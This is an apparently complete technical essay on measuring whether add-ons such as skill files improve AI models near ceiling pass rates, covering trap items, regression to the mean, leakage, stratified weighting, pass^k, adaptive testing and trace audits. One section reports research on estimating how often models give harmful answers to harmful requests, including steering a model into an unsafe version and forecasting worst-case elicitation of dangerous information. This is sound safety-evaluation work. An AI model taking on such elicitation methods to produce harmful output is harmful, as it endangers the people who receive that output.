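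The reviewers should be people who know the subject but don't know which arm produced each answer or how the grader scored it. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers per task formed their own judgments before seeing the automated analysis. Another model is a weaker substitute for a human reviewer. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

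Reviewing only one arm's failures for grading errors creates a false gain. Suppose the add-on has no effect and both arms have a true pass rate of 98%, which the grader records as 95.5%. The developer expected the add-on to score higher, so they check its 45 failures, find that 29 are false and correct them. The add-on's score rises to 98.4%, while the bare model's stays at 95.5%. The resulting gain is 2.9 points, although even a perfect add-on could improve the true pass rate by only 2 points.

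The physics audit carries a similar risk. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and Ansari and colleagues then removed the faulty ones for all models. They removed 18 of the 100 questions on UGPhysics, one of the four. GPT-5.6-Sol had trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.0% to 86.5%, and afterwards it led 92.1% to 90.9%. The selection may have contributed to the reversal, though the researchers also changed the grader.

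These choices aren't necessary for the medicines test. It has only 16 answers, so a pharmacist could check all 80 results without knowing which answers came from the model with the file.

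## Selecting items the base model is known to fail

Even with perfect grading, an add-on has only two failures to repair on the medicines test. A developer who wants more failures can look for prompts that the base model gets wrong, such as questions about children's doses or about two medicines that share an ingredient. These are *trap items*, prompts chosen or written because the base model fails them or probably will.

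Selecting items the base model is known to fail lowers the baseline score, which appears to greatly reduce the number of items needed. Depending on how the two arms' failures overlap, detecting an add-on that halves the failures takes about 780 to 2,300 items at a baseline of 98%, and 24 to 55 at a baseline of 50%. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) made a similar case for hard benchmarks in general. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the failures as a rise from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl estimated that detecting it takes a hundred times as much data. The paired formula gives a factor of 10 to 12, because scores also vary less near the ceiling.

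Finding the traps takes work too. If a 2% failure rate comes from the model failing 4% of prompts half of the time, the developer has to run nearly 1,400 prompts several times each to find 55 traps. But the search needs only the base model, and the developer can reuse the same traps to test several add-ons. The more serious problems concern how to interpret the results.

### Failures that disappear on a second run

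Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts contains 20 hard ones, which the bare model passes 20% of the time, and 980 easy ones, which it passes 97% of the time. The developer runs the pool once, keeps every prompt that fails, and runs those again. On average, this happens:

| | In the pool | Fail the first run | Of those, pass the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 20 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| Easy prompts | 980 | 29.4 | 28.5 |
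| Total | 1,000 | 45.4 | 31.7 |

About two thirds of the selected prompts are easy ones that the model failed by chance. If the developer reruns the model on the same 45 prompts without changing anything, about 70% pass. If the developer instead adds an add-on that has no effect and compares the second run with the recorded failures, the add-on appears to raise the pass rate from 0% to about 70%.

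Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, after noticing that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* attributes it to random error combined with extreme first scores, and notes that it is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme without a comparison group. If a programme enrols last year's most expensive patients, their costs will usually fall whether or not the programme helps them.

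Language models show the same pattern. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared pairs of models from the Llama and Qwen families question by question. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where the baseline was low and mostly fell where it was high. Regression to the mean did not explain everything. The Llama comparison showed gains in law and losses in physics, while the Qwen comparison showed the reverse, and regression alone would not be expected to favour different subjects in different model families.

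The developer can avoid this problem by using the first run only to choose prompts, then running both arms again. The bare model and the model with the worthless add-on then each pass about 70% of the 45 prompts, and the difference between them is zero on average. The developer also learns from the new runs that the headroom on these prompts is about 30 points, not 100.

Repeating the selection run screens out most of the easy prompts that failed by chance. If the developer runs the pool three times and keeps the prompts that fail at least twice, about 18 hard prompts and 3 easy ones remain. The bare model's pass rate on these prompts in fresh runs is about 30%.

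*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of very difficult academic questions and describes trying to remove those that leading models could answer, so low scores were partly by design. The models still scored above zero on the remaining questions, which the paper attributes to noise in the models' answers.

A stricter procedure uses new items as well as new runs. The test in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) is built from families of problems, each of which can produce many versions with different numbers. The researchers kept a family if Claude Sonnet 5 failed at least two of three trial versions at a 1% tolerance and at least one at a 5% tolerance. They then tested models on new versions that shared no parameters with the trial ones. As the paper notes, these new versions still come from families selected because the model failed them, so the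 results hold for the five families in the test.

### How hard the traps should be

Items that the base model always fails are ideal for testing some add-ons. For example, if a retrieval source supplies a dose limit that changed after the model's training, the model is very unlikely to pass the question by luck without the source, so even a single pass with it is strong evidence that the source helped.

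An instruction to take more care works differently, because it may only shift the odds a little on every prompt. Suppose it doubles the odds of passing:

| Pass rate without the instruction | With it | Gain | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 points | about 1,200 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | about 130 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 point | about 2,400 |

The last column assumes 80% power, one run per arm, and the stated pass rate for every item. Items that the model almost always fails are nearly as uninformative here as items it almost always passes. Items it passes about half the time are best, and adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers, aim for that range for the same reason.

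Items the base model sometimes passes are also safer to use, because a passing answer shows that they can be passed. The items it always fails include any that are impossible to pass. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in 59% of the tasks that its model had not solved consistently.

However, it takes many runs to recognise a middling item. The pool of 1,000 prompts has no middling items, since every prompt passes either 20% or 97% of the time. If the developer runs each prompt five times, about 13 will still look middling because they pass two or three times, and 8 of those will be easy. With ten runs, only two or three prompts pass between four and six times, and almost all of them are hard.

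Wang warns that anyone who filters questions or models their difficulty should deal with run noise first. When that noise is high, a few questions cannot give a reliable signal, and the analyst cannot reliably attribute the noise to particular questions. A developer who can run each prompt only once or twice is probably better off choosing prompts by subject, for example every question about children's doses, than by their recorded scores.

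### Tests built against one model

Researchers were building tests from model failures well before skill files existed. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied how the choice of model affects such a test. They used AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the text and removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. They applied it to four sets of language questions, using 18 different models as the filter.

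The filtered tests were much harder. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, which is not far above chance. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model that shared its pretrained base with the filter usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model to measure a test's difficulty.

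A with-and-without test on traps does what they advise against, because its baseline comes from the model whose failures defined the traps. Fresh runs remove the part of this bias that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences in what two models get wrong.

Bowman and Dahl argued that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can do well on such a test by making different errors instead of fewer, because the test lacks the examples that would expose its new errors. Filtering also removes examples that test skills the old model has already mastered.

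A fine-tune can benefit in the same way. Suppose the bare model always fails the same 20 of 1,000 prompts, and a fine-tune fixes 15 of them but breaks 15 others. Both models pass 98% of the full set, but on the 20 prompts the bare model fails, the score rises from 0% to 75%. Rerunning the models on those 20 prompts does not remove this apparent gain.

Selecting questions that the model fails also selects questions with faulty answer keys. If 2% of the answer keys in a pool are wrong, and the model answers 2% of the other questions incorrectly, about half of the recorded failures come from wrong keys. Phang and colleagues saw a sign of this in their filtered tests, which contained more of the examples on which human annotators disagreed. They could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

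*Humanity's Last Exam* seems to have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of the benchmark's physics questions found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The *Humanity's Last Exam* paper cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Very difficult questions are also hard for their writers to check, so selection is probably not the only cause.

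### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from easy questions that models failed, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs. They then wrote variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout, and kept the variants that at least one of seven models failed. Using several models instead of one makes the test less dependent on any single model's weaknesses.

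This filter is loose, because a question that all five models pass 97% of the time still has a 46% chance of producing at least one failure in 20 runs. On fresh runs, the panel models that appear in the published results scored between 60% and 85%. Question writing ended in July 2026, and the five best models, all released after that, scored between 96% and 98% in the paper published that November. New models can therefore score near the ceiling on a set of traps within months, so a developer who moves to a new base model has to measure the baseline on the traps again.

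Kelly and colleagues regained some headroom with a stricter score. The final test has 136 families of four prompts, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every prompt correctly in all four runs. The best model scored 92.4%, and the fifth-best scored 80.5%.

After removing questions that too many people got wrong, the researchers audited the remaining 251 families and dropped 115, for reasons including ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task. A developer who needs 50 sound traps may therefore need to write about 100. The study has no comparable figure for questions that the models always passed, so it does not show how many of these faults came from selecting questions the models failed.

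A trap can be so narrow that a model fails one prompt but none of its variants. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. A developer who finds one failure and writes three similar prompts may therefore have one trap and three ordinary items.

Intuition is a poor guide to which items a model will fail. Kelly and colleagues gave people the original questions and compared their accuracy with the models' in each category. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and much better on counting objects in pictures, where the models did poorly. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

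### Traps written by the author of the add-on

Many developers write the traps themselves, often with the add-on's instructions in mind. Suppose the medicines file tells the model to state the maximum daily dose in the first sentence, and a trap fails any answer that gives the dose later. The bare model fails and the model with the file passes, though both may give the patient the same information, so the test measures whether the model follows the file's rules rather than whether those rules help patients.

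SkillAudit, in *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment*, hides the scoring rules from the bare model. This does not solve the problem, because the rules still come from an analysis of the skill file and may reward its conventions as well as its usefulness.

Education researchers know this problem from trials of teaching programmes. Using reviews of reading and mathematics programmes, Slavin and Madden (2009) compared tests of content taught only to the treated pupils with tests of content that both groups had studied equally. The first kind showed much larger effects in every comparison. One review body, the What Works Clearinghouse, averaged the two kinds of result, while another, the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, excluded the first kind.

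*Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2024) examined a broader category, tests that researchers develop for their own studies. Across 54 effects from 32 studies, effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on these tests than on independent ones. Treatment effects varied from item to item, but accounting for that variation only reduced the gap to 0.12. Most of the gap is therefore still unexplained, which makes it hard to correct for afterwards.

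Having someone else write the trap questions is easier. A pharmacist who has never seen the medicines file could write questions that patients get wrong answers to, and list what a safe answer must contain. If the pharmacist doesn't care where in the answer the dose appears, the assertions won't test its position.

Drawing test tasks at random from an existing collection also keeps the developer from choosing them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a module for applying legal rules with several conditions, and states that its three original test tasks were chosen to fit the module. The researchers then drew six more tasks at random from the 153 remaining candidates in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, and recorded the selection before reading the task descriptions. Most of the six involved classifying a single clause, which the module was not built to do. The draw therefore also gave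 a rough idea of how common the module's target problems were in the collection.

### Leakage and tuning

Even independent traps lose their value if the add-on contains their answers. For SkillsBench, Li and colleagues had an AI agent check each submission for skills that gave away the solution, and they rejected the tasks that failed. Skills could not contain filenames, exact commands, constants taken from the task, or references to particular test cases. Each skill had to explain how to approach a whole class of tasks and be written independently of the benchmark's specifications.

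An audit of the medicines file could start by searching it for every drug name and number in the traps. If the file states the daily limit for paracetamol and a trap asks for that limit, a pass shows only that the model can find the figure in the file. That may be all the developer wants from a reference document. To test whether the file's general advice carries over to other drugs, the developer needs traps about ones it doesn't mention.

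Tuning can leak the test into the add-on even if nobody copies an answer. A developer sees that the model still fails a trap, adds a sentence to the add-on, and runs the test again. After a few rounds, the add-on fits those particular traps, and its score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles others of the same kind.

Choosing among versions has a similar effect even if the developer never reads the traps. Suppose ten versions of the file would each pass 50% of traps in the long run. If they are tested on one set of 40 traps and their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 62% on average. The developer will pick that version and overestimate its pass rate by about 12 points.

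The usual protection is to divide the traps before any tuning begins, so that the developer works on one part and keeps the other for a final test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) used a similar split to study automatic loops in which a model proposes changes and a rule determines which to accept. Its main experiment used a pool of 256 items for feedback, separate sets of 16 to 256 items for selecting changes, and 600 fresh items per task for measuring the result. One of the acceptance rules also required a change to pass a confirmation step after it was selected.

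A held-out set gives a fully independent test only once, because if the developer sees the final score, revises the file and tests it on the same traps again, those traps have become part of the tuning. Trap generators such as the engineering families help because they can produce a new set for every round.

### From traps back to ordinary use

A large gain on items the base model is known to fail shows only that the add-on helps on such items, even if they are sound, independent and held out. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined a repair to a model's internal calculations for cases in which the model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when it is reworded. Only 27 of 621 reworded questions qualified as strict failures. The repair had a positive effect on the failure cases, but the paper concludes that this supports "a local effect in a subset, not a generally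 beneficial intervention".

An add-on's effect in actual use depends on how common the traps are. If it gains 40 points on traps that make up 1% of use and changes nothing else, it gains 0.4 points overall, or 4 fewer failures in 1,000 uses.

Survey statisticians handle this with *stratified sampling*. They divide a population into groups, or strata, sample each group separately, and weight the results by the groups' true shares. If stratum h makes up a share w_h of use and the add-on changes its pass rate by d_h,

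difference in use = Σ w_h × d_h,

standard error = √(Σ w_h² × SE_h²).

Suppose the developer tests 100 traps and 1,000 ordinary prompts, with one run per arm:

| | Share of use | Repaired | Broken | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 traps | 1% | 45 | 5 | +40 points (+29 to +51) |
| 1,000 ordinary prompts | 99% | 4 | 4 | 0 points (−0.6 to +0.6) |
| Weighted total | 100% | | | +0.4 points (−0.2 to +1.0) |

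Pooling the 1,100 prompts without weights would give a gain of 3.6 points, nine times too large.

The add-on clearly works on the traps, but the interval for its effect across all use includes zero. Almost all of the uncertainty in the total comes from the ordinary prompts, because they carry 99% of the weight. A simple random sample of 1,100 prompts would have given an interval of about ±0.7 points instead of ±0.6, so the traps narrowed it only slightly. A few dozen traps are enough to show that an add-on repairs a known weakness, but not that it improves the product.

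The test must also include ordinary prompts, because the score cannot fall on items that the bare model always fails. In SkillsBench, skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, and a test made only of such items could not have shown any decline. In the example above, a loss of just over 0.4 points on ordinary prompts would cancel the gain on the traps. If the two arms disagree on 1% of ordinary prompts, the developer needs about 4,900 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a loss that small, though 1,000 can still rule out serious damage.

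The weights also need evidence, which the developer can get by drawing a random sample of real questions and counting how many meet the definition of a trap. If 10 out of 1,000 do, the 95% interval for their share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and a 40-point gain on traps adds between 0.2 and 0.7 points to the overall score in use. This works only if the developer can tell whether any given question meets the definition, which is possible for "asks about a dose for a child" but not for "resembles the prompts I thought of".

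If the traps came from a random pool, the selection run supplies the weights. In the pool of 1,000 prompts, the 45 that failed the first run represent 4.5% of use, and a random sample of the other 955 can represent the rest. Both arms need fresh runs on both groups. Suppose an add-on raises the pass rate on hard prompts from 20% to 97%. It then gains about 27 points on the 45 failures. It also gains 0.3 points on the others, because a few hard prompts passed the first run by luck. The weighted total is 1.5 points, which matches the true gain over the whole pool.

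A developer can weight failures by severity as well as frequency. If a failed trap means a wrong dose for a child and a broken ordinary answer means a missing heading, the developer might accept five more missing headings per 1,000 uses to avoid four wrong doses. The developer should set these weights before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find weights that make almost any add-on look worthwhile.

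## Measures that still move when pass rates do not

Any estimate of how an add-on performs in use depends mostly on ordinary prompts, and the base model alone passes nearly all of them. A developer who can't find enough failures among these prompts can keep them and measure something other than whether each assertion passed.

### All-or-nothing scores

Counting a prompt as passed only if it passes every assertion creates headroom, as it did in SkillForgeBench. If each prompt has ten independent assertions and an add-on raises the pass rate per assertion from 98% to 99%, the share of prompts that pass all ten rises from 82% to 90%. The gain is almost 9 points instead of 1, and the headroom before the add-on is 18 points instead of 2.

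Counting only complete passes does not make the test more powerful. If outcomes in the two arms are independent, the planning formula requires about 243 prompts with this strict score and about 232 when the developer counts assertions separately. The strict score shows a larger gain, but scores near 82% vary much more by chance than scores near 98%, which cancels the advantage. The strict score needs slightly more prompts because it treats three failed assertions on a prompt the same as one.

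In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Sol 1.7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on single answers, with margins of error of about 1.6 points on each score. When a model had to pass all four prompts in a family in all four runs, the lead grew to 6.4 points, but the margins also grew, to an average of 5.8.

Researchers who test agents often require repeated success on the same task. They write the probability that k runs all succeed as pass^k. If a task passes c of n runs, the unbiased estimate is

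pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. A task that passes five of six runs scores 5/15, or 33%, for k = 4. The obvious shortcut, (5/6)⁴, gives 48%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut is too high on average, and derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate for a task with true pass rate ρ:

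variance = Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (ρ²ᵏ⁻ʳ − ρ²ᵏ),

where r goes from 1 to k and the square bracket is the probability that two random sets of k runs have r runs in common. With six runs and k = 4, raising ρ from 98% to 99% raises pass^4 by 3.8 points. By this formula, the standard deviation of pass^4 at 98% is also 3.8 times that of the ordinary pass rate, so repeated success gives no extra power either.

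Pass^k, the probability that a model passes k times in a row, shows how failures are distributed. A model that always fails the same 2% of prompts has a pass^4 of 98%, while a model that has a 2% chance of failing each prompt has a pass^4 of only 92%. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on every task in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run and had a pass^5 of 49.1%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^5 would have been about 10%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that conditions shared between runs, such as task difficulty or cache state, can only raise pass^k above the pass rate raised to the power k. Pass^k is still an average over tasks, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds paired tests to find individual tasks on which an agent became more or less consistent.

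Counting a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds reduces headroom. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after fine-tuning on business tasks. The fine-tuned model was clearly better on single attempts, but the difference was no longer significant when each model had five attempts per task, and it almost disappeared with twenty.

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when a partial success is worthless, or when an agent has to do the same job every day without supervision, but it is a poor way to measure an add-on that makes gradual improvements, because fixing four of five failed assertions on a prompt leaves the score unchanged. It also magnifies errors unrelated to the add-on. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of good assertions at random, a flawless model scores only 74% with ten assertions per prompt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs,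 but those refusals lowered its all-or-nothing score by 4.4 points.

### Probabilities in place of samples

Miller's method scores a one-token answer by the model's probability of the correct token, instead of sampling an answer and marking it pass or fail, so it can pick up small changes. If an add-on raises that probability from 98% to 99.5% on every question, the improvement shows on each one, whereas detecting it from sampled answers would take hundreds of questions. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly, the method removes two thirds of the variance.

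The method requires access to the probabilities and doesn't work if the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. It also doesn't show whether a change matters, which depends partly on how often the model is used. An add-on that lowers the chance of a wrong answer from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand makes little difference over 500 uses but a large one over 500 million.

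Long answers have no single token to inspect, and sampling them until a rare failure appears takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test with one answer per request would have put both models near the ceiling.

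Some of those harmful answers may be grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still get at least one flag on 63% of requests when each request is sampled 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a reliable grader.

To reduce the number of samples, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the change:

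estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. A developer could estimate the risk in each arm this way, but only with access to the model's weights.

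*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second version of the model. It samples from the original model and periodically shifts the sampling budget toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. It chooses those answers using the model's internal representations, so it doesn't suit most hosted models either.

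### Forecasting rare failures

These methods estimate the risk for a given prompt. A failure may also be rare because few prompts cause it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this randomness in the inputs from randomness in the outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a much larger set.

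They first measure each query's *elicitation probability* p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where one query in n has a score of at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a larger set. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and on a straight line it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

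Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst value among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst value among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

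Most of these tests measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, predictions of whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, though they expect the method to extend further. Because the line depends on ten queries, another sample of queries could give a noticeably different forecast.

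They did not use forecasts to compare a model with and without an add-on. Forecast errors of up to a factor of ten are considered good, so such a comparison could show that an add-on makes the worst case a thousand times less likely, but probably not that it halves the risk. Using the same queries in both arms would cancel some of the error, and repeating the comparison on new sets of queries would show how much remains.

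### Harder conditions

The developer can also make the same tasks harder. A patient might mention a child's age at the start of a long conversation and ask about the dose twenty messages later, or keep pressing for a higher dose after the model has advised against it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests whether agents succeed repeatedly under stresses like those of real use.

Angell and colleagues collected 25 ordinary rewrites of each harmful request and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewrite raised this probability from about one in a million to 19%. A safe answer to one version of a request is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer other versions safely.

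Close variants can also add nearly as much evidence as new prompts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, results on prompts from the same family correlated at only 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. By the design-effect formula, four such variants provide about as much evidence as 2.5 to 3.1 independent prompts. The correlation may be higher for ordinary paraphrases, since the paper's variants often changed more than the wording.

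An effect measured under harder conditions applies to ordinary use only if the failures have similar causes. Kelly and colleagues also tested models with less reasoning before each answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks barely changed, from 69.9% to 66.8%. An instruction to work step by step might look very effective at the lower reasoning setting because it restores reasoning that the model already does at the higher one. It would then help little in normal use, where most of the remaining failures are visual.

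Testing on a weaker base model has the same problem. A gain there shows that the instructions can work, but the stronger model may not need them or may follow them differently, as Cheng and colleagues' mixed results suggest.

One way to check whether an effect found under harder conditions holds at normal difficulty is to vary the difficulty in steps, such as conversations of 2, 5, 10 and 20 messages, and see whether the failures and the effect change gradually. If an add-on raises the pass rate from 70% to 85% in the longest conversations, and the odds ratio is the same in short ones, the add-on should raise a 98% pass rate in short conversations to about 99.2%. The constant odds ratio is an assumption, but results at the intermediate lengths can support it or rule it out. Reading the few failures at normal difficulty is another check, because they should resemble the ones that the add-on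 fixes under harder conditions.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive tests keep the conditions the same and choose items that suit the model's level. They rely on *item response theory*, which education researchers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. In its common two-parameter form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The *Fisher information*, which measures how much an answer adds to the precision of the ability estimate, is

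I = a² × P × (1 − P).

If two items discriminate equally well, one that the model passes half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it passes 98% of the time.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used results from 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of items on six benchmarks. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, gives a model one item at a time, updates the estimate of the model's ability, and then picks the remaining item that is most informative about that ability. They tested it on many training checkpoints from six other models.

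With 50 items per benchmark, scores from Fluid Benchmarking fluctuated about a third as much between successive training checkpoints as accuracy on 50 random items did. When used to predict a model's rank on a related benchmark, they were off by 8.8 places on average, compared with 15.2 for accuracy. Much of the improvement in prediction came from the scoring method, while most of the stability came from the choice of items. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's accuracy stayed flat over the last 30% of training while its estimated ability kept rising. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a set of 100 random questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

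However, adaptive testing can't create hard items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the items none of the 102 models solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A better model quickly reaches those items, and the method can't tell which of them are harder. The difficulty estimates then need new results from stronger models. The eight medicine prompts have no difficulty estimates. Once a model passes all eight, its best-fitting ability estimate is infinite unless the analyst assumes a limit in advance.

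The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability, but an add-on may change which questions are harder than others. The medicines file could make questions about maximum doses easy and leave questions about drug interactions as hard as before. A single ability score would then depend on which questions the test selected. To keep the comparison paired, the developer can use separate runs of the bare model to choose the questions, then give the same ones to both arms.

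### Auditing what the agent does

An add-on can change how an agent works without changing whether it passes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, measured such changes on 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, the benchmark that Han and colleagues built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each task once with a skill and once without it. A program then compared the two traces, which are records of everything the agent did:

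1. It sorts the events in each trace into reading, writing, executing, searching and thinking.
2. It divides each trace into up to five kinds of phase: orientation, implementation, validation, debugging and finalization.
3. It matches up the phases of the two traces, then the steps within them whose stated reasoning uses similar words, and records where the actions differ. It also records files that only the agent with the skill wrote.
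4. It applies fixed rules to label each difference with any of five patterns.

Two of the patterns are constructive: following a procedure from the skill that the bare agent lacks, and handling an edge case that the skill lists. Repeating work to no effect is neutral. The destructive patterns are copying text from the skill where it doesn't fit, and adding content that the task didn't ask for.

| Pass rate without the skill | Tasks | Change in pass rate | Tokens, relative to no skill | Labels |
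|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 37 | −0.5 points | 1.64 times | 415 |
| 50% to 90% | 10 | +3.6 points | 2.77 times | 92 |
| Below 50% | 2 | 0 points | 2.60 times | 15 |
| All | 49 | +0.3 points | 1.91 times | 522 |

The pass rate changed on only four tasks, yet the program assigned 522 labels. Tasks near the ceiling made up 76% of the total and accounted for 80% of the labels, a figure Zhou, Liu and colleagues emphasize, so labels were only slightly more common there. The table does show that the measure still varies between tasks on which the pass rate can't rise.

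The extra token use in the middle group comes almost entirely from one task, on which the agent with the skill used 22 times as many tokens as the agent without it, for a gain of 14 points. On the other nine tasks, it used about 0.6 times as many on average. Across all 49 tasks, the median ratio was only 1.09. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the increase. If one of two runs happens to use twice as many tokens as the other, the ratio is 2 or 0.5 depending on which arm had the longer run, and the average of those two ratios is 1.25.

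A larger weakness is that the study ran each arm only once, so it can't separate the skill's effects from ordinary differences between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tool-calling tasks. The order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the similarity of their inputs was only 0.69. About 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps. In the trace audit, 84% of the differences came in the orientation and implementation phases, and these may therefore be weak evidence about the skill's effects.

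Some labels, such as the one for copied text, are harder to explain by chance. That label applies when at least three consecutive words or symbols from the skill appear in one agent's files and not in the other's. Chance could still produce such a difference, because skill files for programmers contain many common commands, and a bare agent might well write one of them in one run and not in the next.

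Using the same program to compare two runs of the bare agent (an A/A test) would help settle this. If that produced 8 labels per task, the skill could account for only about 3 of the 10.7 in the study. Differences between two runs with the skill also matter, because a skill may make the agent more or less consistent. No one checked the labels against human judgments.

### Preferences, cost and time

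Two answers can pass every assertion and still differ in quality. In a *blind preference comparison*, a judge sees both answers unlabeled and in random order, and picks the better one. If the arms are identical, each wins half the comparisons on average, so an arm's win rate can rise as far as 100% or fall as far as 0%.

If judges preferred the answer with the medicines file on all eight prompts, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.008, compared with 0.5 for the pass rates. But detecting a 60–40 preference with 80% power takes about 190 prompts, and more if there are ties. Several judges reading the same eight pairs do not count as more prompts.

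Judges may prefer an answer for its length, tone or layout rather than its safety. Patients might prefer an answer that gives a dose without asking about other medicines, while a pharmacist would consider it less safe. The developer should therefore choose judges who can recognize the relevant harm and ask them a narrow question, such as which answer is more likely to prevent an overdose. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the difference, since a slightly clearer sentence in every answer could produce an 80% preference.

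Cost and time have no ceiling, and they may determine whether an add-on that leaves quality unchanged is worth keeping. Milletarì and Kundu suggest recording tool calls, retries and tokens alongside success. A few very long runs can dominate the average, so the median ratio or the average log ratio better describes the typical task, though the plain total still matters for the bill.

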